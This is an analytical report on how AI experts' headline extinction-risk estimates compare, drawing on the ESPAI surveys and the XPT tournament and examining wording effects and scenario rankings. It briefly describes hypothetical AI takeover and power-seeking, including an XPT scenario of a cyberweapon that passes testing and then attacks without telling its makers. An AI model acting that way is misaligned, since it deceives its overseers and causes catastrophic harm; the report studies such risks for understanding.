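# Do AI experts who give similar risk estimates agree on specific catastrophe scenarios?

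## What does a headline risk estimate leave out?

A headline risk estimate, informally called p(doom), is one person's single probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly grave outcome, usually humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future. Many AI researchers, forecasters and company executives have given one, and the published figures cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who puts it at effectively zero.

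Headline estimates often measure different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects a number of them, notes that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. Lists of estimates can also give different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), lists him at about 50%, though both works draw on a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI.

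Suppose everyone settled on one definition and one deadline. Two people could still arrive at the same figure by quite different reasoning, and Growiec and Prettner show how. They break the risk of an AI takeover into four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people;
- p₂, that it takes over the important decisions;
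- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
- p₄, that a system whose goals start out right cannot be corrected when they later go wrong.

Doom can come from bad goals at the outset or from good goals that go bad, so the total is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

With every probability at one half, the formula gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Other inputs give nearly the same answer.

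| Illustration | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| AI certain to arrive, takeover unlikely | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| AI certain to arrive, takeover likely, bad goals rare | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |

Growiec and Prettner chose these values to match well-known public estimates, and they warn against attributing them to anyone. Even so, people who held the three views would respond differently to the same news. Someone with even odds at every step who learnt that transformative AI was certain to arrive would have to double their estimate to about 38%. The other two would keep their estimates, because they had already assumed it. The formula covers only takeover, so it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which give people more ways to arrive at an estimate near 20%.

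### Two bodies of evidence

The largest collection of answers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), an online questionnaire for researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They heard from 738 authors at two machine learning conferences in the summer of 2022. In October 2023 they heard from 2,778 authors at six venues, about 15% of those contacted. Respondents gave probabilities, dates or points on a scale, and most questions went to a random subset of the sample.

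The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was smaller and much more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. In a post written with the institute, Williams counts 169 participants: 89 superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy on short-run questions, and 80 experts in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and wrote down their reasons. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

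### Three routes to catastrophe

Most of the disasters people have in mind when they give a headline estimate fall into three categories. The first is misaligned AI takeover, in which a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend gains power that people cannot take back. The second is misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI, for example by engineering a virus. The third is authoritarian control, in which a ruler or small group uses AI to keep a population under a regime it cannot overthrow. This is also misuse in a loose sense, but it belongs in its own category because the harm is lasting subjection and need not involve mass death.

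Whether the last route counts towards the headline estimate depends on the question's wording. The XPT's extinction question, as Hadshar gives it in the institute's post on AI risk, was about the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or cut the population below 5,000. A dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive would not count, however long it lasts. ESPAI's questions also include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and a respondent could reasonably read that phrase as including or excluding a dictatorship, since the dictator is human.

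ESPAI's 2023 round asked 1,345 respondents about eleven specific ways in which AI could cause harm, including dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. It asked how much concern each scenario deserves over the next thirty years, but not how likely each one is. In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and that the answers don't show which. So nobody can convert these ratings into shares of a headline estimate.

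Even if experts gave proper probabilities for each route to catastrophe, these couldn't simply be added together, because the routes overlap. One XPT team, in a rationale that Hadshar reproduces, imagined a military programme that trains a cyberweapon to seize industrial control systems and start a nuclear war against a hostile state. The weapon passes its test, then launches a real attack without telling its makers. This scenario involves both misuse and misalignment. If someone gives misalignment 6% and misuse 6%, and 2 percentage points of each refer to mixed cases like this one, the chance of at least one of them is 10%, not 12%. The sum can also be lower than the headline estimate if the person has accidents or some other route in mind. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which asked which scenarios people found most plausible, had the same problem and lists the mutual exclusivity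 of its scenarios as a limitation.

### Four kinds of agreement

Experts can agree on the overall risk estimate, the ranking of scenarios, the timing, or the difficulty of the technical problem. Agreement on one of these implies little about agreement on the others.

Experts agree on the number if most of their answers fall within a factor of two or three of the median. That threshold is a judgement call, but some threshold is necessary. If two groups share a median but individual answers range from near zero to above 50%, that would count as evidence against agreement.

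Experts agree on the ranking if most of them put the same route to catastrophe first. An expert who estimates a 3% risk and another who estimates 30% agree in this sense if both think a misaligned AI is the most likely cause. Two experts with the same total estimate disagree if they rank the routes in opposite orders.

Timing covers when advanced AI arrives and how soon afterwards things could go wrong. Experts agree on timing if they give similar median dates with a similar spread around them, rather than medians decades apart. If their dates jump by decades when a survey rewords the question, that suggests they have no settled view to share. Timing also affects the risk estimate whenever the question has a deadline, so people can give the same estimate while disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is. For example, two people might both give a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and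 think that only advanced AI could cause it. If one is sure that such AI will exist by then, that person thinks it carries a 10% risk. If the other gives its arrival only a 20% chance, that person must think it carries a 50% risk once it arrives.

The last kind concerns how hard it is to build AI that pursues the goals its developers intend. Here agreement would mean similar answers about how difficult the problem is next to other problems in AI, and about whether the effort people are likely to make will be enough. A field in which half expect ordinary engineering to take care of it, and half doubt that anyone will solve it in time, does not agree. Quite a lot can hang on this. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith once built an estimate for 2070 out of separate steps, and Hadshar lists four of them:

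- 65% that AI systems of the dangerous kind become possible and affordable;
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them;
- 40% that systems which never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones which do but still look attractive to deploy;
- 65% that some deployed systems then seek power with very large effects, such as a trillion dollars of damage.

These probabilities multiply to about 14%. Someone who accepted all of them except the one for the difficulty step would get 27% if they put that step at 80%, or about 3% if they put it at 10%.

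### An invented example

In this invented example, two experts each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the three routes to catastrophe do not overlap and that nothing else contributes.

| | Misaligned AI takes control | Misuse | Authoritarian control | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Expert B | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
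| Smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A and B both put the total risk at 10%, but their estimates overlap by only 3 percentage points, which is the sum of the smaller value for each route. The other 7 points in each estimate come from a danger that the other expert mostly discounts. This difference would matter to anyone choosing a policy, because removing all risk of misuse would lower B's estimate from 10% to 2% but A's only to 9%.

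The figure of 3 depends on how the routes are divided. If misalignment and misuse are merged into a single category, the experts appear to share all 10 points, since each gives 9 to the merged category and 1 to authoritarian control. Dividing the routes more finely can only lower the shared total or leave it unchanged. A survey with broad scenario items will therefore tend to find more agreement than one with narrow items, even among the same people.

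### What group results can hide

Surveys mostly report medians, which can hide a split like this one. In a group of 100 invented experts, half like A and half like B, the median headline estimate is 10%. The medians for the three routes are 4.5%, 4.5% and 1%, which suggest a moderate who worries equally about misalignment and misuse, although no expert in the group holds that view. If one more expert like A joins, the medians become 8%, 1% and 1%, and the group appears to hold A's view, although 50 of its 101 members hold B's. The full spread of answers for each route would show that the experts disagree about misalignment and misuse. Readers would also need to know which answers came from the same person to see that the experts who gave one of these routes a high estimate gave the other a low one.

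ESPAI supplies only some of that information, by design. According to AI Impacts, the survey software gave most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This method works well for estimating what the whole group thinks about a single question, and it keeps the questionnaire short while letting the survey test several wordings. But it limits what anyone can conclude about one person's set of views. Suppose half of the invented experts get the question about misalignment and the other half get the one about misuse, and in both halves about 50% answer 8 and 50% answer 1. Those results are equally consistent with a population of As and Bs and with one in which half the people give 8 to both dangers and half give 1 to both, which would be an ordinary divide between worriers and sceptics.

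The problem is most serious for loss of control. ESPAI asked one question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, another about the same outcome from human inability to control AI, and a third with a hundred-year limit. No respondent saw more than one of these, so the survey cannot show how much of a person's general estimate comes from loss of control. Subtracting one group's median from another's does not help either, because the narrower question about control had the higher median, 10% against 5%.

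Some of the answers came from the same people. Nearly everyone gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes and answered one of those three questions, and about half the sample also rated the eleven scenarios. An analyst with the raw data could check whether people with high headline estimates worry about different scenarios from people with low ones. That would be useful, though it would still compare probabilities with ratings of concern.

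XPT participants explained their forecasts at length, discussing timing, mechanisms and misalignment. But the tournament asked one question about AI catastrophe and one about AI extinction, without dividing either by scenario, and the summaries give each team's arguments rather than each forecaster's. Readers can learn which considerations came up, but not how much of any one forecaster's estimate rested on each.

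### When separate communities reach the same conclusion

This is relevant to the common argument that AI catastrophe should be taken more seriously because people from different fields, who don't share a background or a social circle, have independently concluded that it could happen. Agreement matters more on this subject because track records help so little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had known answers, and finds no meaningful correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and views on long-run risk.

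The argument is sound when the communities mean the same thing, but it needs more care if they differ as A and B do. Suppose A speaks for one community and B for another. Counting only the risk that both accept gives 3%, while averaging their estimates gives 10%. If each community understands its own danger best and is merely ignorant of the other's, we should take the higher figure for each route, which gives 17%. The matching headline estimates give no reason to prefer any of these readings, and they can't show whether the two communities worked independently.

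Public statements can also hide disagreement about scenarios. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement, which Field quotes, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't say how AI would cause extinction, so A and B could both have signed it. People who think the risks are overstated can also agree with a general statement of concern. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, about 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

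## How likely do AI researchers think extinction is, and how much does the wording matter?

The most often quoted estimate from AI researchers is a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. It comes from the 2023 round of ESPAI, which included four differently worded questions about the worst outcomes. The answers varied more than the single figure suggests.

### Who answered

AI Impacts tried to email everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% for the 2022 survey. Large surveys often have lower response rates, and Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that predicts about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 recipients. The results would still be misleading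 if the 85% who did not reply held different views on AI risk from those who did.

The team tried to keep people with strong opinions from being overrepresented. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 for about 16 minutes' work, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to take part. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

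The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to reply, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these traits had no clear link with views about advanced AI, but women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so AI Impacts thinks that correcting for their underrepresentation would make the results slightly more worrying.

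A more common suspicion is that people who already fear AI are more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts accepts that they probably are, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the overall median. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the overall result.

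Researchers who refuse to take part because they find the subject silly would bias the results in the opposite direction. From a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts guesses that people who stay away because of their opinions could make up something like 10% of non-respondents, which would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If they would all have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the published answers. According to AI Impacts, that percentile is 5%, the same as the published median, because so many people gave exactly that answer.

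### Four questions and a wide spread

The three extinction questions all use the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The fourth question is about the long-run value of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For this question, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

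| Question | Round | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 | 5% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23.0 | 5% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 | 10% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26.0 | 10% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 | 5% |
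| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 14% | – | 5% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | – | 5% |

The means on the three extinction questions are about two to three times the medians because a minority of very high answers pulls them up. The spread of answers matters more for judging agreement. On the general extinction question, Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the 2023 answers covered 19 percentage points. People mostly answer in round numbers, so that range almost certainly ran from 1% to 20%. If so, at least a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, and at least a quarter answered 20% or more. At most half can have answered within a factor of three of the median (about 1.7% to 15%). By the test proposed earlier, AI researchers do not agree on the probability of extinction.

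Some researchers who give high estimates are optimistic about AI overall. On the HLMI question, 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The HLMI answers are also inconsistent with the others. The mean was 9% on the HLMI question and 16.2% on the general extinction question, a gap far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The HLMI answer ought to be the higher one, because "extremely bad" is, if anything, a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, and assuming that HLMI will exist ought to raise the risk. In 2022 the two means were close, at 14% and 15.7%, but the HLMI mean then fell by about a third while the general extinction mean barely changed.

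The question format may explain part of the gap. When respondents have to divide 100% among five outcomes, giving more to disaster means giving less to something else, whereas a question about extinction alone involves no such trade-off. But respondents in 2022 also had to divide 100% among the outcomes, so this can't easily explain why the gap opened in 2023. Some of the change may be noise, since only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but not for the means.

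### Higher estimates for a narrower question

Researchers gave higher estimates of extinction when the question mentioned loss of control, even though losing control of an advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction. The probability of extinction through loss of control cannot be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances overall. It should be lower for anyone who also worries about other causes, such as terrorists using AI to engineer a virus.

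The published standard deviations show whether chance could be responsible. The standard error of a mean, which measures how far it is likely to stray because of who happened to be in the sample, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. For 2023 that gives 23/√1321 = 0.63 for the general question and 26/√661 = 1.01 for the control question. The standard error of the gap between them is

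√(0.63² + 1.01²) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The gap was 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, with a standard error of about 2.7, which is weak evidence by itself. Weighting the two rounds by their precision gives a gap of roughly 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1. Software assigned the questions at random, so the people who saw the control wording were not more anxious to begin with.

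The medians, 5% for the general question and 10% for the control question, make the effect of the wording look bigger than it was. Because answers cluster at round numbers, a median can jump when only a few people answer differently. In 2023, 47% of those who saw the general question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who saw the control question. That small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The means, which differ by about a fifth, are a better guide to the size of the effect.

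In another way, the gap understates the problem, because researchers who attributed some of the risk to causes other than loss of control should have given a lower estimate on the control question. If they attributed a quarter of the risk to other causes, for example, their mean on that question should have been about 12%, 7 points below the actual 19.4%.

The best-known explanation, from psychology, is that a specific cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people tend to judge what they can easily imagine as more likely. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people. They asked others about an earthquake in California causing a flood with the same death toll. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood in California would also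 be a flood in North America. The two ESPAI questions have the same structure.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes a related problem in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until they are asked to think about it, and then give it too much weight. This could inflate the answers to all of ESPAI's extinction questions. It would inflate the control answers most if the control wording gave respondents more to think about.

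Some respondents may also have misread the control question. It asks about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction, and a hurried reader could assume the inability and estimate only the chance that it would lead to extinction. If 5% of respondents answered 80% for this reason, and everyone else answered as people did on the general question, the mean would rise by 3.2 points, the entire 2023 gap. Alternatively, the phrase "advanced AI systems" may have made people think of more powerful machines than "AI advances" did.

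The earthquake explanation has the most independent support, but ESPAI's data cannot distinguish it from the others. A fourth version of the question, about deliberate misuse, would help to do so. If it also drew higher estimates than the general question, then naming any cause probably raises estimates. If it didn't, a problem with the wording of the question about control would be more likely. Until someone runs that test, the 10% median is poor evidence that researchers see loss of control as the main danger.

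### Adding a deadline

Adding a hundred-year limit changed the answers less. The mean was 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it. That gap of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.1, so it could be due to chance. Both medians were 5%. The share of people who answered 10% or more fell from 47% to 41% with the limit, which is harder to attribute to chance. The limit probably did lower estimates slightly, which is consistent, since an outcome can't be more likely within a hundred years than over all time.

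Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. Researchers could believe this if they expect very capable AI within a few decades and think the danger would follow soon after. The means would also be this close if respondents had a general sense of how risky AI is and paid little attention to the deadline. Since nobody answered both versions of the question, the figures fit either explanation.

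AI Impacts uses the narrower questions to support its headline. It reasons that if the median respondent gives at least 5% to extinction or disempowerment within a century, or from loss of control alone, then the group must think the total risk is at least 5%. This assumes that people give part of a risk no more than they would give the whole, and the control answers cast doubt on that assumption. AI Impacts doesn't need this inference, because the median answer to the general question was also 5%.

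### Extinction or disempowerment

The phrase in the three extinction questions combines a future in which everyone is dead with one in which people are still alive, perhaps in large numbers and even in comfort, but have permanently lost all say over what happens to them. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived.

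That is a sensible reason, but it means nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main limitations and suspects the share is low. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more worried about other things in conversation. Newspaper reports that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the answers support.

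The merged wording can also hide the kind of disagreement that separated experts A and B. One researcher might answer 10% mostly because of the risk of extinction by an engineered pandemic, and another mostly because of the risk of a gradual, irreversible transfer of decisions to machines. AI Impacts warns that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "disempowerment" does.

### Percentages and odds

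Wording had a much larger effect when Karger and colleagues, who ran the XPT, asked members of the public about extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique of a later project by the same institute, reports the results. When people answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. When they gave odds in the form "1 in X", it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median in the odds version was 1 in 30 million.

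Before answering, people given the odds version also read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. Either the examples or the switch to odds could have lowered the answers, and the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

AI Impacts doesn't think ESPAI's 5% would also fall sharply, even though ESPAI's respondents answered in percentages too. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, which would be very strange ways to express a one-in-a-million chance.

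These arguments address rounding well, but they are weaker against the possibility that many respondents had no estimate to round. Someone who has never thought about the question, and only feels that extinction is unlikely, has to turn that feeling into a number on the spot. They might choose 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, or one in a million after reading about lightning, because either number seems low in its context. The public's answers moved so far that many people in that experiment were probably in this position, and some AI researchers may be as well.

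There is some evidence that experts' estimates are firmer. ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable AI gave similar or slightly higher estimates than those who had thought less. If reflection tended to bring people down to one in a million, those who had thought more should have given lower estimates. But this isn't an experiment, and people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it. The AI experts in the XPT spent months on such questions, and their final median estimate for extinction by 2100 was still a low single-digit percentage.

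So rewording the question probably wouldn't lower AI researchers' estimates a millionfold, but it could easily cause a smaller shift. The lowest answers are the least reliable. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, would not be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% really stood for tiny fractions of a percent. The median would still be 5%, but researchers would disagree even more than the published spread suggests. AI Impacts could largely settle the question by giving a random half of its next respondents the odds version, some with the examples and some without.

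### The critics and AI Impacts' reply

Soon after the survey's release, several researchers criticized it, partly for its questions, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some told respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions.

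Only the question about long-run value assumes HLMI, so the objection to that assumption doesn't apply to the three extinction questions. The value question also had the lowest mean of the four in 2023, so the assumption is very unlikely to have inflated the headline figure. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer, because asking for a probability of extinction does suggest that extinction is worth considering, and some people who would never have raised the subject will give it a few percent. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. That might make extinction less prominent, though it could also make people more worried.

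Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that respondents had to speculate about extinction without knowing how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. This is the most serious criticism for learning whether researchers fear the same thing, because each respondent could imagine a different mechanism. It doesn't show that the 5% is too high, since respondents gave higher answers to the one question that pointed even vaguely towards a mechanism.

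Other critics doubted that the right people had replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the six venues left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to take part because they get less email. Highly cited authors did reply less often, which supports her second point, but seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. The missing ethics conferences are a gap because people who study the harms of existing systems might well answer differently. Researchers from the four venues added in 2023 answered much like those from the original two, but all six are general AI and machine learning venues.

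The article also reported that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival. Grace and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the project. Some researchers suspected that these links had shaped the questions. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs about AI vary more than people think, and that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction.

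AI Impacts returned to the subject in October 2025, in its FAQ on the survey's methods. It argued that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any particular funder. It added that much of the budget went on paying respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on this while trying to introduce bias elsewhere. This is a fair reply to a charge of rigging the results, but it is less relevant to the choice of subject, which bothered many of the critics. People who worry about extinction are more likely to pay for a survey about it, and the press is then more likely to report researchers' views on extinction than their views on discrimination or labour rights.

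Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done any careful risk analysis, and they did not have to give reasons for their estimates. AI Impacts largely agrees. In its FAQ, it calls researchers' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates that need more dedicated study. It defends the survey more modestly, by pointing out that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The answers do refute that claim, because if nobody in the field were worried, only an implausibly large bias could lead almost half the respondents to give a 10% chance or more.

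## Which specific scenarios worry AI researchers most?

ESPAI's eleven harm scenarios are more specific than its extinction questions. The 1,345 researchers who rated them chose whether a scenario deserves no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. They were most worried about false information. The two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth.

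### The eleven scenarios

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) list the scenarios from most to least extreme concern. The table keeps their order but shortens some longer descriptions. The last column is the share of respondents who called for substantial or extreme concern.

| Scenario | Group | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | Misuse | 86% |
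| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends | Misuse | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | Authoritarian control | 73% |
| AI systems worsen economic inequality by benefiting certain individuals | Social harm | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | Misuse | 73% |
| Bias in AI systems makes unjust situations worse, e.g. in hiring | Social harm | 30–71% |
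| A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe | Loss of control | 30–71% |
| People spend more time with AI systems and less with other humans | Social harm | 30–71% |
| Near-full automation of labor leaves most people economically powerless | Social harm | 47% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | Loss of control | 30–71% |
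| Near-full automation of labor makes people struggle to find meaning | Social harm | 30–71% |

The paper shows the five scenarios with a range only in a bar chart without numbers, so the limits come from its text. Every scenario scored above 30%, and none of these five scored higher than inequality, at 71%. Grace and colleagues also report that more than half of respondents called for substantial or extreme concern about six scenarios. Five of those six are the scenarios with the highest shares in the table. Economic powerlessness can't be the sixth, because it reached only 47%, so exactly one of the five scenarios with a range had a majority. At least one of the two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals therefore did not.

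With about 1,345 answers, a share of 73% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points, so small differences near the top may be due to chance. The 7-point gap between false information and manipulation of public opinion is too large for that, but authoritarian control, dangerous groups and inequality are practically tied.

Respondents could also add a scenario of their own. Only 115 did, and 75% of them thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The list may have covered most of what researchers had in mind, or many may have skipped the question because it was optional.

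### Comparing the groups

AI Impacts didn't sort the scenarios into groups, and some would fit in more than one. For example, "AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends" could refer to misuse, such as a government running a propaganda campaign, but it could also refer to a recommendation algorithm that nobody designed to affect politics or an AI system seeking influence for itself.

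The three misuse scenarios average 79%, and authoritarian control is at 73%. Exact figures for the two loss-of-control scenarios are missing, but they are at most 71% and 50%, so their average is at most about 60%. That puts misuse ahead of loss of control by at least 19 points. If manipulation of public opinion were counted as loss of control instead, the lead would still be at least 12 points.

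Concern varies most among the social harms. Researchers were much more concerned about inequality (71%) than about people becoming economically powerless (47%), and they ranked the loss of meaning last. As a group, these scenarios don't rank clearly above or below loss of control.

The shares also measure agreement, which is high when 86% of researchers think a scenario deserves serious concern and lowest when about half do. Researchers agreed most about false information, which was already a familiar problem in 2023. They were much more divided about at least one of the scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals, although these scenarios are closest to what many people mean by AI catastrophe.

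Respondents rated the scenarios one at a time and could call all eleven extremely concerning, so their ratings don't show which scenario each researcher would put first. The shares in the table add up to between about 600% and 700%, which means the average respondent thought six or seven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. The shares for false information (86%) and dangerous groups (73%) add up to 159%, so at least 59% of respondents must have thought this about both. Many of them may be equally worried about the two.

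### What "concern" can mean

The ratings don't separate likelihood from severity, and the two can produce opposite rankings. Suppose a researcher thinks AI-made falsehoods are 95% likely to do 1 unit of damage, and an AI with the wrong goals is 5% likely to do 1,000 units. The falsehoods rank first by likelihood, but the AI ranks first by severity and by expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity (50 against 0.95). Respondents rated their "concern", so this researcher could reasonably put either first.

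There is some evidence that researchers' answers depended partly on how likely they thought each scenario was. Economic powerlessness is more extreme than inequality and would presumably be worse, yet far fewer researchers were seriously concerned about it. Grace and colleagues compare this 47% with polls of the American public, in which 50% of people were concerned about AI replacing jobs and 68% about mass unemployment. They likewise suggest that more extreme scenarios may have drawn less concern because people thought them less likely. The polls fit this explanation only loosely, since mass unemployment sounds worse than the replacement of jobs but worried more people.

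The thirty-year limit also affects the answers, though less so for false information and bias, which don't require very powerful AI. A researcher who expects such AI to arrive in the 2060s could rate both loss-of-control scenarios low and still give a high probability of extinction on a question with no deadline.

Another limitation is that few of the scenarios describe anything on the scale of extinction. An engineered virus could kill most of humanity, but that scenario's wording also covers a weapon that kills a few hundred people. The scenario in which AI with the wrong goals causes a "catastrophe" comes closest, though people use that word for events of very different sizes. In the other loss-of-control scenario, AI systems only reduce the role of humans in decisions, which is much milder than the "permanent and severe disempowerment" in the extinction questions. A respondent who was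 very worried about permanent disempowerment might not have recognised it in that description.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the ranking hard to take seriously as a list of the biggest dangers, because these researchers expect AI that can eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. He suggests that some respondents may have expressed concern for social reasons or considered only today's kind of AI. The second explanation seems more plausible, because the question didn't tell respondents to assume very capable AI. It also fits a 2023 YouGov survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which the most common concern was misleading video and audio deepfakes, shared by 85% of people. Researchers and the public may have been thinking of the same news stories.

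A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), avoided part of the problem by asking about concern, likelihood and severity separately. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's responses in between. The 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of risks in their own areas of expertise, and chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for both concern and severity, as did the centralisation of power. But overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth for concern and only twentieth for severity. The comparison is imperfect because specialists rated the severity of each risk, while everyone chose their top concerns. Still, it is good evidence that a ranking by concern can't substitute for a ranking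 by severity.

### Does the ranking conflict with the extinction estimates?

Researchers gave their highest estimates of extinction when asked about human inability to control AI, yet they ranked loss-of-control scenarios in the lower half of the list, which at first seems contradictory. Similarly, thezvi finds it odd that researchers gave such high probabilities of extinction but worried most about deepfakes, since he would feel "extreme" concern about a 10% chance of extinction.

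The published figures don't show that anyone was inconsistent. About half of those who saw the control question gave a probability of at least 10%. If all such people also thought loss of control deserved serious concern, then about half of the respondents should have said so for at least one of the two scenarios, and they may well have. One of the two could have had a majority by itself. Even if each had only 40%, more than half of the respondents could have chosen at least one, as long as many people chose only one. Those same people could have been even more likely to express concern about false information, since they could choose that as well.

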